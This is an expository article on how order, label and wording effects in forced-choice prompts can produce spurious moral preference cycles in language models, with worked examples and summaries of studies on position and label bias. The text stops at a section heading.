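# Order, label and question-wording effects that create false moral preference cycles in language models

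## Pairwise moral questions and preference cycles

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. People use these models for decisions that weigh one moral value against another, in fields such as hiring, medicine and criminal justice, so researchers want to know which wrongs a model treats as worse. A common method is to show the model two wrongs at a time, record which one it picks as worse, and build a ranking from many such picks.

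The method cannot produce a consistent ranking when the model's choices form a cycle. For example, a model may pick injuring a passer-by as worse than betraying a friend, betraying a friend as worse than defacing a shrine, and defacing a shrine as worse than injuring a passer-by. Perhaps the model compares wrongs in a way that no single scale can capture. But the cycle may also come from the order in which the researcher presented the wrongs, the labels they carried, or whether the model had to name the worse option or the better one. In that case, the cycle is not evidence about how the model weighs wrongs.

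### A forced-choice question

A forced-choice question makes the model pick one of two options. A moral one can look like this:

> Choose the situation you think is morally worse.
>
> Situation 1: Someone injures a passer-by.
>
> Situation 2: Someone betrays a friend.
>
> Answer with the number only.

This is a simplified form of the prompt that Wasson, Song and colleagues used in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues instead labelled their options A and B and asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer. In both cases, the researcher has to decide which option comes first and how to label each one, though neither decision has any moral content.

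Because the model has to choose, a full set of pairs has no ties or gaps. *Extracting preference relations from data* notes that, in general, forced-choice answers are complete by construction if every pair comes up exactly once and no answer is missing. But a model with no moral basis for choosing between two wrongs must still name one, and some other feature of the prompt may then determine its choice.

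A constructed example will help. Suppose that a model's answers depend on three fixed degrees of wrongness:

- A, injuring a passer-by: wrongness 3
- B, betraying a friend: wrongness 2
- C, defacing a shrine: wrongness 1

The numbers are invented. The letters name the three wrongs but are not the labels used in the prompt, where A might appear as "Situation 1" in one question and "Situation 2" in the next.

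### Reading the answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, or single characters such as digits. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure then draws one. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. When the model answers with one of two single-token labels, a temperature of T divides the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, by T. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1, the probability of "1" rises to about 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.55 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the model always answers "1".

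Some researchers set the temperature to 0 and take a single answer. This takes little compute, but it hides how close the choice was, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 yield the same answer. The answer is also not fully deterministic in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and that batch size affects the rounding in the model's arithmetic. Such tiny differences could presumably flip the verdict on a pair of wrongs when the probability is near 0.5.

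Another approach is to ask the same question many times at a temperature above 0. The share of answers that favor an option estimates its choice probability, which is how likely the model is to pick it over the other option in that form of the question. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) had models choose between gambles under ten random seeds and in both orders, giving 20 answers for each pair in each question format. Such counts mean little unless the researcher also reports the temperature, because the same model answers more consistently at a low temperature than at a high one.

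Researchers can also read the probabilities of the first answer token directly instead of sampling an answer. Wasson and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "1" and "2" to add up to one. This changed them little, because the two labels together already held between 98.4 and 99.99 per cent of the probability, depending on the model. One query then gives a choice probability that would otherwise take many samples to estimate. At temperature 0 the model prints the more probable label, so the choice between the two methods matters only at higher temperatures, as *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, points out.

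The weakness of first-token reading is that it records the model's answer before any reasoning. Models that may elaborate before they answer sometimes reach a different conclusion, so Wasson and colleagues call it an assumption that the first-token probability reflects the model's preference. The method is also becoming harder to apply. GPT-6.2 supports neither a temperature setting nor requests for token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Fable 5.2 always thinks before it answers and that a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. For models like these, researchers mostly have to rely on repeated samples at a temperature they did not choose.

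### Why a cycle rules out a ranking

Transitivity is the rule that if A is at least as wrong as B, and B is at least as wrong as C, then A is at least as wrong as C. A triad is any three options together with the three pairwise choices among them. A preference cycle is a set of three or more choices that lead back to the first option, as when a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

No ranking can fit all three choices. A ranking would let us give each wrong a number, with higher numbers for worse wrongs. Because the model picked A over B and B over C, A's number would have to be higher than B's, and B's higher than C's, so A's would be higher than C's. But the model picked C over A, which requires C's number to be higher than A's, so no set of numbers works. Someone who asks such a model how to avoid the worst of the three wrongs gets no stable advice, because for each wrong there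 is another that the model picks as worse.

Real models produce such cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models which of two people a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a clear margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

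Researchers usually look for cycles one triad at a time. When every pair has a definite winner, this is enough to detect any cycle, because longer cycles always contain a cycle of three. Seven wrongs give 21 pairs and 35 triads. The rate of cycles needs a baseline, because random answers to a triad often form a ranking. Of the eight possible patterns, six are rankings and two are cycles, so a model that chose at random with equal odds would produce a cycle in a quarter of its triads on average. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish, used the same baseline. Random answers are much less likely to form a complete ranking when there are more options. Wasson and colleagues calculate that of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns for seven options, only 5,040, or 0.24 per cent, are rankings.

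Mazeika and colleagues found a cycle rate below 1 per cent in the largest models they tested, compared with the baseline of a quarter, using triads drawn from 500 possible states of the world. They pooled the answers from both presentation orders before looking for cycles, so the figure does not show how many cycles one order alone would have produced.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

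Transitivity as just defined applies to fixed verdicts, but a model's answers usually vary. Let P(A, B) be the probability that the model picks A as worse than B. Two standard conditions extend transitivity to these probabilities.

Weak stochastic transitivity holds if, for any options A, B and C, P(A, C) is at least 0.5 whenever P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 0.5. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes it as "exactly the transitivity of the preference relation", where preferring one option to another means choosing it at least half the time. Song and colleagues state that the condition holds if and only if one can give every option a number such that the option with the higher number wins at least half the time.

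Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter requirement. Under the same conditions, P(A, C) must be at least as large as the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C). If A lies above B and B above C on a line, the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the other two gaps, and a wider gap should make the higher item more likely to be chosen. In the running example, suppose that the difference in wrongness equals the log-odds of the choice. A gap of 1 then gives a choice probability of about 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88, which satisfies both transitivity conditions. The numbers in the other two rows of the table are also invented.

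| Case | P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | holds | holds |
| Ranking without a common scale | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | holds | fails |
| Cycle | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | fails | fails |

In the middle row, the majority answers still rank the options A, B, C, but the strong condition fails because it requires P(A, C) to be at least 0.90. In the bottom row, C beats A with probability 0.60, which creates a cycle. When no pair has a probability of exactly 0.5, a triad violates the weak condition if and only if it forms a cycle.

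The term "intransitive" does not always refer to a cycle. Chawla and colleagues measure violations of the strong condition, so their count includes triads like the one in the middle row, which can still be ranked. Such triads are common in people's choices. A review by Rieskamp and colleagues, cited in *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, found many violations of the strong condition but little evidence of violations of the weak one. Moral choices also seem to vary without forming cycles. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested 28 people and found that everyone's choices were consistent with the weak condition, although a model that allowed only rare departures from a fixed ranking performed poorly.

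Most ranking methods give each option a single score, so they assume weak stochastic transitivity whether or not researchers test for it. When the condition fails, these methods still produce a ranking, but according to *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026), the results become hard to interpret.

### Spurious and residual cycles

The order, labels and wording of a forced-choice question can change the answer even when they are morally irrelevant. A position effect is a change in choice caused by the order of the options. A label effect is a change caused by the options' labels, such as A and B or 1 and 2. A polarity effect occurs when the answers to "which is worse" and "which is better" imply different rankings. Any of these effects can make a consistent moral ranking appear cyclic if it is stronger than the moral difference between the options.

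Suppose a triad forms a cycle in one form of the questions. The researcher then asks about each of the three pairs in every arrangement of the morally irrelevant features, equally often, and combines the answers for each pair. If the combined choices fit a ranking, the original cycle was spurious. If they still form a cycle that sampling noise cannot explain, the cycle is residual.

Both terms depend on what the researcher balanced. A researcher who swaps the options between slots but always asks which is worse has not balanced polarity, so a cycle that survives the swap may still disappear when half the questions ask which is better. A spurious cycle still consists of answers the model actually gave, and the model may well give them again to a user who puts the questions in the same way.

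Sampling noise is a separate source of false cycles. The choice probabilities in the running example contain no cycle, but if a researcher samples one answer per pair, the chance of drawing A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6 per cent. The opposite cycle is just as likely, so about one run in eight will show a false cycle. More samples help, though slowly when a choice is close. With 20 answers to a pair whose true choice probability is 0.6, the majority still favours the wrong option about one time in eight.

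Researchers can distinguish sampling noise from a spurious cycle by repeating the same questions in the same form. Repetition averages out the noise, but a spurious cycle remains because the irrelevant feature biases the answers the same way each time. The cycle disappears only when the form changes. Reading first-token probabilities involves no sampling, so sampling noise cannot explain a cycle among them.

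When answers are sampled, a statistical test is needed to decide whether they violate transitivity. Song and colleagues compute a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a model that obeys weak stochastic transitivity than one that permits cycles. They count a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything between as inconclusive. A cycle that persists after balancing but has an inconclusive Bayes factor does not yet qualify as residual. According to Chawla and colleagues, earlier work has typically attributed such inconsistencies to noise around a single ranking, an assumption that this kind of test can check.

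A model may also change its verdict for the good reason that the moral facts have changed. Suppose the passer-by's injury is a broken leg when compared with the betrayal but a bruise when compared with the shrine. The model judges the broken leg worse than the betrayal, the betrayal worse than defacing the shrine, and defacing the shrine worse than the bruise. These answers fit a single ranking of four options, and they look like a cycle only if both injuries are recorded as A. Wasson and colleagues similarly argue that it may be reasonable for a model to reorder its moral principles when the content of the cases changes, but that the order in which two cases appear should not affect which is worse.

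## Position effects: first or second in the prompt

A forced-choice prompt lists one option first and the other second, and a position effect can favour either position. In psychology, primacy is people's tendency to favour whatever comes first, and recency is their tendency to favour whatever comes last. Researchers use the same terms for language models, and with two options, recency means favouring the second.

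In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) define primacy and recency relative to particular options. A model shows primacy if there is some set of options from which it disproportionately picks whichever comes first. The same model can therefore show primacy with one pair of options and recency with another, as the models they tested did.

### The content difference and the position term

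Suppose a researcher asks a model which of two wrongs, X and Y, is worse. The log-odds that the model picks X depend on where X stands:

- X in the first slot: log-odds of X = c + p
- X in the second slot: log-odds of X = c − p

The content difference, c, is the part of the model's preference that doesn't depend on position. It is positive if the model leans towards X as the worse wrong and negative if it leans towards Y. The position term, p, is what the first slot adds to whichever option is there. A positive p means primacy, a negative p means recency, and zero means no position effect. The sign in front of p changes in the second line because Y is now first.

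In the running example, injuring a passer-by (A) has a wrongness of 3 and betraying a friend (B) has a wrongness of 2, so c is 1. The table gives the probability that the model picks A as worse, for three invented position terms.

| Position term | A printed first | A printed second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

A position term of 0.4 changes the probabilities but not the majority verdict. With a term of 1.5, the model usually names whichever wrong comes first. The order decides the majority verdict whenever p is larger than c in absolute value. Defacing a shrine (C) has a wrongness of 1, so A and C are 2 apart, and a term of 1.5 cannot reverse that verdict. Moving A to the second slot only lowers its probability from 0.97 to 0.62. The same position term can therefore reverse the close comparisons in a triad but not the wide one, which is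 how it can create a cycle.

If a researcher asks the question in both orders, the average of the two log-odds is c, and half the difference between them is p. There are two measurements and two unknowns, so this split fits any pair exactly. It assumes nothing about how the model works unless the researcher treats p as the same for every pair.

The value of c also reflects any non-moral feature that stays with a wrong when it changes position in the prompt, such as the length or vividness of its description.

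### Robust preferences, fragile preferences and indifference

At temperature 0, a model picks the same slot in both orders if its position bias outweighs its preference between the two options, or if it has no preference. Yin and colleagues call the case with no preference tie-breaking and regard it as relatively harmless. When the model does have a preference, the order distorts it, and in one of the two orders the model picks the option it would otherwise rank lower.

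Their method for telling the two apart relies on temperature. They ask about each pair in both orders, equally often, first at temperature 0 and then many times at temperature 1. They then sort the model's attitude to options a and b into one of three kinds:

- **Robust preference for a:** a wins in both orders at temperature 0 and wins more than half of the answers at temperature 1.
- **Fragile preference for a:** each option wins about half of the answers at temperature 0, because the same slot wins in both orders, but a wins more than half at temperature 1.
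- **Indifference:** each option wins about half of the answers at both temperatures.

An example with invented utilities, which are numbers for how good each option is to the model, illustrates the fragile case. Option a has a utility of 5, option b has 5.1, and the first slot adds a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, a wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when it comes first, and b wins by 5.3 to 5 when it comes first. Each option wins once, so the results don't show the model's small preference for b.

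To imitate temperature 1, they add random noise to the utility of the first option, drawn evenly from the range −0.4 to 0.4. If a comes first, its utility is 5.2 plus the noise, against 5.1 for b, so a wins unless the noise is below −0.1. That covers 0.5 of the 0.8-wide range, a probability of 0.625. If b comes first, its utility is 5.3 plus the noise, against 5 for a, so b wins unless the noise is below −0.3. That covers 0.7 of the range, a probability of 0.875. The first option wins most of the time in both orders, but b wins more often when it is first than a does. Averaged over the two orders, b wins 62.5 per cent of the time.

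Position effects hid preferences in real models. Yin and colleagues asked three models to choose between paint colours, using twelve pairs for which the order of the options had determined nearly every answer at temperature 0. With 600 answers per pair at temperature 1, eight of the twelve pairs showed a statistically significant preference. In a similar test with résumés, five of twelve pairs did. The preferences were mostly slight. For GPT-4o-mini, one of the three models, no colour pair had a split more uneven than 56 to 44.

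The log-odds may explain why a fragile preference tends to look slight. With a content difference of 1 and a position term of 4, the model picks its preferred option 99 per cent of the time when that option comes first and 5 per cent of the time when it comes second, or 52 per cent averaged over the two orders. A larger position term brings this average closer to 50 per cent, so it takes more answers to distinguish a fragile preference from indifference. A researcher who can read the token probabilities can avoid the problem by averaging the two log-odds, which still gives 1.

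A model with a fragile preference between two wrongs still has an ordering of them, and better questioning can recover it. If the model is indifferent, there is no ordering to recover, and a ranking that puts one wrong above the other reflects only how the researcher asked.

### Two good options and two poor ones

The main experiments in *Fragile Preferences* used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, small models that newer ones have since replaced. The models chose which of two colours was best for a child's room, or which of two job candidates had the stronger résumé. Yin and colleagues sorted the options into four tiers of quality. For GPT-4o-mini, the top tier of colours included Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and the bottom tier included Onyx and Obsidian. The colour prompt named the two colours in a sentence, without letters or numbers, and the model replied with the name of a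 colour, so labels such as A and B cannot explain the results.

The next table gives the percentage of answers that were for the first colour at temperature 1. Without a position effect, every figure would be close to 50. The last row comes from repeating the colour test with a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Model | Ideal | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
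| Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Every model favoured the first of two good colours and the second of two poor ones, though the models switched at different levels of quality. The pattern was the same for résumés: all three models picked the first candidate more often than the second in the top tier, and each picked the second candidate in all 192 comparisons in the bottom tier.

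We can infer little about ordinary questions from these figures, because Yin and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either option. The figures show how strongly an option's position can affect the model's choice when the content gives it little reason to prefer either one.

It is unclear why the quality of the options should matter. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit reference point from its training data. It would then overrate options above that point, which would produce primacy, and penalise options below it. They admit that this explanation does not easily extend to three-option questions, where GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle option.

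The finding might matter for moral comparisons because two wrongs are both, in a sense, poor options. But Yin and colleagues always asked for the best option, whereas a moral question usually asks for the worse one. The model may rate the second of two poor options as better, in which case it would name the first wrong as worse. Or it may tend to pick the second of two poor options whatever the question asks, and so name the second wrong as worse. Their experiments cannot show which is right.

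On either account, the position effect could depend on how serious the two wrongs are. A list that runs from rudeness to murder might then produce primacy in some pairs and recency in others. A researcher who averaged over the whole list could find almost no position effect, even though order decided many individual verdicts.

### Clear choices and close ones

If the slot matters only when p outweighs c, position effects should be rare in clear choices and common in close ones. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, provide a good test of this, though with investments instead of wrongs. They asked models to choose between two portfolios, Option A and Option B, by answering with one letter. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk.

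For seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the log-odds of the two answer letters directly, which avoided sampling noise. They presented each pair of portfolios in both orders. A model that chooses by content must change its letter after the swap, so picking the same slot both times shows that position decided the choice.

Each model saw three kinds of portfolio pairs, with 180 pairs of each kind. In the first kind, one portfolio dominated the other, with a better combination of return and risk. In the second, the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk. In the third, the two portfolios were nearly equal on a utility scale that Buchanan and Foster had estimated from the models' choices.

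| Kind of pair | Average size of the content difference, in log-odds | Pairs decided by position |
|---|---|---|
| One option dominates | 6.1 | 0 of 1,260 |
| Trade-off | 4.2 | 14% |
| Nearly equal | 1.8 | 42% |

The share of pairs decided by position rose as the content difference shrank, as expected from comparing p and c. It also varied by model. On trade-offs, position decided 4 per cent of the pairs for Gemma 4 31B and 20 per cent for Qwen3 8B. On nearly equal pairs, the share ranged from 27 per cent for Gemma 2 9B to 59 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller of the two Llama models in the study was less affected, at 38 per cent.

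In about one in seven trade-offs counted in Buchanan and Foster's appendix, models chose whichever portfolio was in the favoured position, even though the portfolios differed. These counts do not support the claim in their main text that position affects models' choices only when the portfolios are identical, and so has no economic consequence.

Comparisons between different kinds of wrong seem closer to the investment trade-offs than to the pairs in which one portfolio dominates the other. Injuring a passer-by and betraying a friend differ in kind, and neither is worse in every respect. Breaking one of a stranger's fingers versus breaking two is more like a dominated pair, since breaking two is worse. The exact percentages may not carry over from investments to morals.

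Buchanan and Foster also gave the models pairs of identical portfolios, for which c is zero, so any lean comes from the position term alone. Six of the seven open-weight models, all but Gemma 4, favoured the first slot. Llama 3.1 8B leaned only mildly, giving its favoured slot about 58 per cent of the probability on average, while Qwen3 14B leaned almost entirely to one side. Five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did the same.

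The same study gives reason to doubt that a model has a single position term. For Qwen3 14B, the lean on identical portfolios corresponds to log-odds of about 7.6, but the average position term on portfolios that differed was only about 1.4. For Qwen3 8B, even the direction changed, with an average term of 0.3 on one selection of pairs, suggesting primacy, and about −1.0 on pairs drawn at random from the same range of portfolios, suggesting recency. A position term estimated on one set of wrongs may therefore be a poor guide to another set.

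When Buchanan and Foster had four of the models explain their thinking before choosing, the position term grew in magnitude in all four. It went from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.30 to −1.14 in Qwen3 8B. Order did not necessarily decide more of the choices, though, because a model that has just argued for one option may give it nearly all of the probability, which would enlarge the content difference as well.

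Option A always came first, so swapping the portfolios changed both the position and the letter of each one. The position bias that Buchanan and Foster describe could therefore partly be a preference for the letter A. They report that randomly chosen labels made no meaningful difference to their results, which suggests that position is the main cause. The colour experiments avoid this problem because they had no labels.

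### Evidence from moral questions

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the moral tests, found little sign of position effects. The researchers gave 19 models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. They listed the groups as unlabelled bullet points and had the model complete a sentence about which one the car should save. They ran each dilemma at temperature 0 with the groups in both orders.

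Eighteen of the models gave the same answer in both orders between 94.1 and 99.5 per cent of the time. The exception was GPT-3, the oldest model tested, at 87.1 per cent. If a model always picks one of the two groups, its answer changes with the order only when it picks the same position both times. Position therefore decided between 0.5 and 6 per cent of the choices for most models and about 13 per cent for GPT-3, and these figures can be compared with those for the portfolios.

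The trolley results do not show that moral questions are immune to position effects. GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent model in that test, at 99.5 per cent. Yet when Yin and colleagues asked it about colours at temperature 0, it picked the same slot at least 98 per cent of the time in every tier. The choice of pairs most likely explains the contrast. Many of the trolley dilemmas set people against pets or a larger group against a smaller one, and GPT-4o-mini saved the people over the pets every time. Yin and colleagues kept only pairs that were hard for the model to separate. A consistency rate therefore depends on the questions as much as on the model, and the same model could score much lower on a list of wrongs with many near-ties.

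*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how the order of a model's output affects its verdicts. Four models read everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had to say who was at fault. When the models had to explain themselves before giving the verdict instead of afterwards, 22.8 per cent of the verdicts changed. The share ranged from 13 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B. The study does not measure a position effect, because each prompt contained a single conflict and no options changed slots. But the size of the change is a reason to hold output order fixed in an experiment on position.

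Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the models at a temperature of 0.4, so some verdicts would have changed even with an identical prompt. To measure this noise, they had the models judge the same texts three times and found that the verdicts differed in 8.3 per cent of cases. Studies of position need a similar baseline whenever they sample answers. In the running example, a model with no position effect picks A over B with probability 0.73 in either order. If a researcher samples one answer per order, the two answers will still differ about 39 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues largely avoided the problem by setting the temperature to 0.

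*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which includes more recent models, studies how eleven models respond when a user disputes their answer. In the moral part, the models read 240 short first-person accounts and judged whether each narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang report that both order effects they checked were zero for one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each question contained only one action, so the order tested was presumably that of the two verdicts, not that of two wrongs.

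Even for verdicts, finding no position effect in GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence that it has none. The model hardly changed its answers in the study for any reason. When Huang and Zhang replayed its first answers with various follow-up lines, it switched 2 times in 24,000. Most of the accounts were also easy for the models to judge. In the other ten models, a user's mildly worded disagreement moved the verdict by about 40 percentage points more on borderline cases than on cases where the model had always given the same answer. Like position, a user's opinion comes from outside the account and affects the verdict most when the content is evenly balanced. To test whether a model like GPT-6 Astra has a position effect when comparing wrongs, a researcher would have to find wrongs that it rates as almost equally bad and then swap their order.

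## Label effects: A and B, 1 and 2

A model with a label effect may answer "1" more often than "2" regardless of which wrongs the numbers stand for. In most prompts, this effect is hard to distinguish from a position effect, because the option labeled A or 1 also comes first.

### The label term

Take two wrongs, X and Y, with the labels "1" and "2". The content difference, c, and the position term, p, have the same meaning as before. The label term, m, is what the label "1" adds to whichever option carries it, so a negative m means that the model favours "2". In the usual prompt, where "1" comes first, the log-odds that the model picks X as worse are:

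- X in the first slot, labelled "1": c + p + m
- X in the second slot, labelled "2": c − p − m

Swapping the two wrongs while keeping the labels in place reverses the signs of both the position and label terms. The average of the two log-odds is c, so the swap removes both effects from the estimate of the content difference. But half the difference between the two log-odds is p + m, and repeating the swap cannot separate p from m. The position terms that Buchanan and Foster measured with their portfolios are also sums of position and label effects.

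The same problem affects multiple-choice exams. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moves the right answer through slots A to D and notes that this cannot separate label bias from position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same procedure but attributes the resulting changes to position.

The sum can also hide two large effects. If p is 1.5 and m is −1.5, they cancel in the usual prompt, and the model picks injuring a passer-by over betraying a friend with probability 0.73 in both orders. The model looks unbiased, but removing the labels would reveal a strong position effect.

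### Crossing order with labels

A researcher has to vary the labels independently of the slots to separate the two terms. This gives four arrangements, two of which start the list with "2". The table shows the probability that each of three invented models picks injuring a passer-by as worse than betraying a friend, with c equal to 1 as in the running example.

| Slot and label of the passer-by | Log-odds | Position only (p = 1.5, m = 0) | Label only (p = 0, m = 1.5) | Both (p = 0.4, m = 1.1) |
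|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, "1" | c + p + m | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Second, "2" | c − p − m | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| First, "2" | c + p − m | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Second, "1" | c − p + m | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The top two rows are the usual prompt with its contents swapped. The three models are identical in those rows and differ only in the bottom two.

For the model with both effects, the four log-odds are 2.5, −0.5, 0.3 and 1.7, and their average is c = 1. The average is 1.4 when the passer-by comes first and 0.6 when the passer-by comes second, so the position term is half the difference, 0.4. The average is 2.1 when the passer-by is labelled "1" and −0.1 when the passer-by is labelled "2", so the label term is half that difference, 1.1.

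With four measurements and only three unknowns, we can also check whether the three terms simply add up. If they do, the top two log-odds should have the same average as the bottom two. A difference could arise because the model processes a list that starts with "2" less reliably, which weakens its response to the content.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran this design with GPT-4 on a non-moral question. The model was given a reference set of items, such as countries, and asked which of two other sets was closer to it or farther from it. An unbiased model would pick each position and each label half the time. GPT-4 picked the first of the two sets 63 per cent of the time, and when the labels were B and C, it picked B 74 per cent of the time.

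Brucks and Toubia also tried the symbols % and * as labels. This weakened GPT-4's label preference, and it picked % only 54 per cent of the time. But it picked the option listed first 73 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent when the labels were letters. The symbols did not weaken the label effect in Llama 3.1, which picked % over * 77 per cent of the time. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) also found that bias changed unpredictably when they replaced letters with rare symbols.

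Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, applied the same logic to moral choices, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. They swapped the two actions, the two labels (leaving each action in its position) or the two whole lines (leaving each action with its label). The next table gives the percentage of 680 morally ambiguous scenarios in which the model still picked the same action.

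| Model | Actions swapped | Labels swapped | Lines swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 18.7 | 10.7 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 31.9 | 88.2 | 39.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40.9 | 51.3 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 85.7 | 88.8 | 88.5 |

Llama 2 13B chose the same action when that action kept its label, and Zhou and colleagues report that it tended to answer "B" whichever action was labeled B. Gemma 2B instead chose the same action when that action kept its position. If the researchers had swapped only the actions, both models would have looked similarly inconsistent. Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly chose based on the content of the actions.

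### The Moral Machine dilemmas

A label effect can also make a model appear to hold moral preferences that it doesn't have. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found this when they repeated an experiment from Takemoto (2024), *The moral machine experiment on large language models*. Takemoto had given models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. He used the answers to estimate how much features such as the age, sex and number of the people involved affected the models' choices.

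Oh and Demberg's first results with Llama 2 7B matched his almost exactly. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Such constant answers should have produced no preferences, but the analysis still showed strong moral preferences, most of them the reverse of the earlier ones.

The cause was an imbalance in the dataset. Takemoto's program had put pets 6,278 times under Case 1 and 2,039 times under Case 2, with humans the other way round. Number, age, social status, fitness and gender had similar splits of about three to one. Pedestrians always fell under Case 1 and passengers under Case 2. A model that favoured one label, or the position that went with it, would therefore seem to have preferences about species, age and gender.

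Oh and Demberg generated a new dataset in which each feature appeared about equally often under both labels. On this dataset, two versions of OLMo, an open model, answered "Case 2" 99 and 96 per cent of the time and showed almost no preference on many features. Llama 3.1 70B divided its answers much more evenly, with 46 per cent for Case 1 and 53 per cent for Case 2. GPT-4 chose Case 2 59 per cent of the time and Case 1 33 per cent, and its remaining answers were invalid.

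Balancing the dataset keeps a general lean from being mistaken for a moral preference, but it does not make individual answers stable. Oh and Demberg tested stability by giving four open-weight models 16 versions of each prompt, using eight formats with each of the two sets of labels. The formats swapped labels or contents and changed small details, such as the marks that separated the instructions from the cases. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that differed from the answer to the original prompt.

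| Model | "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | Labels swapped | Contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 65 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 10 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 39 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 37 | 19 |

Some of these changes are sampling noise, because the models were run at a temperature of 0.6. The comparison did not include an exact repeat of the original prompt, which would have measured the noise directly, but the mildest change of format gives a rough ceiling for it. That change altered 6 per cent of Mistral's answers, 11 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's and 28 per cent of Llama 3 8B's. Noise could therefore explain much of the 39 per cent for Llama 3 8B, but only a small part of the 78 per cent for Mistral.

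The two-by-two design suggests that the Mistral result reflects a preference for a slot, although Oh and Demberg interpret it as a preference for a particular label. If Mistral had been choosing by label, swapping the labels would have changed which outcome it chose, but it chose the same outcome 90 per cent of the time.

Llama 3.1 70B's results are harder to explain, because swapping the labels changed more of its answers than swapping the contents did. Position and label may affect its answers in opposite directions, so the two effects largely cancel in the usual prompt but not when the labels are reversed. Or the model may perform poorly on lists that start with "Case 2", which Oh and Demberg suspect are rare in training data. The fourth arrangement, with both labels and contents swapped, would have provided the check described above, but it was not among the 16 versions.

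The labels mattered even when the right answer was obvious. In one test, Oh and Demberg had models choose between killing a group of people and sparing it. Llama 2 7B chose to spare the group about 90 per cent of the time with "Case 1" and "Case 2", averaged over the formats, but only 51 per cent of the time with "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 3.1 70B varied much less, choosing to spare the group 99 per cent of the time with the "Case" labels and 94 per cent with the letters.

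Oh and Demberg's results suggest that Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested, had a stable preference in dilemmas where the moral difference was large, and that its answer depended on the presentation in most of the others. This is narrower than their conclusion that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. In one test, they used dilemmas whose options differed in a single feature, and counted an answer as changed unless the original prompt and both content-swapped versions, one with each set of labels, gave the same result. The model changed its answer in only 4 per cent of the dilemmas between humans and pets and 16 per cent of those between more and fewer lives, but in 76 per cent of those between men and women. In the main test, only 12.6 per cent of its answers were the same across all 16 versions, partly because a change in any one version counted against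 it.

### The token or the position

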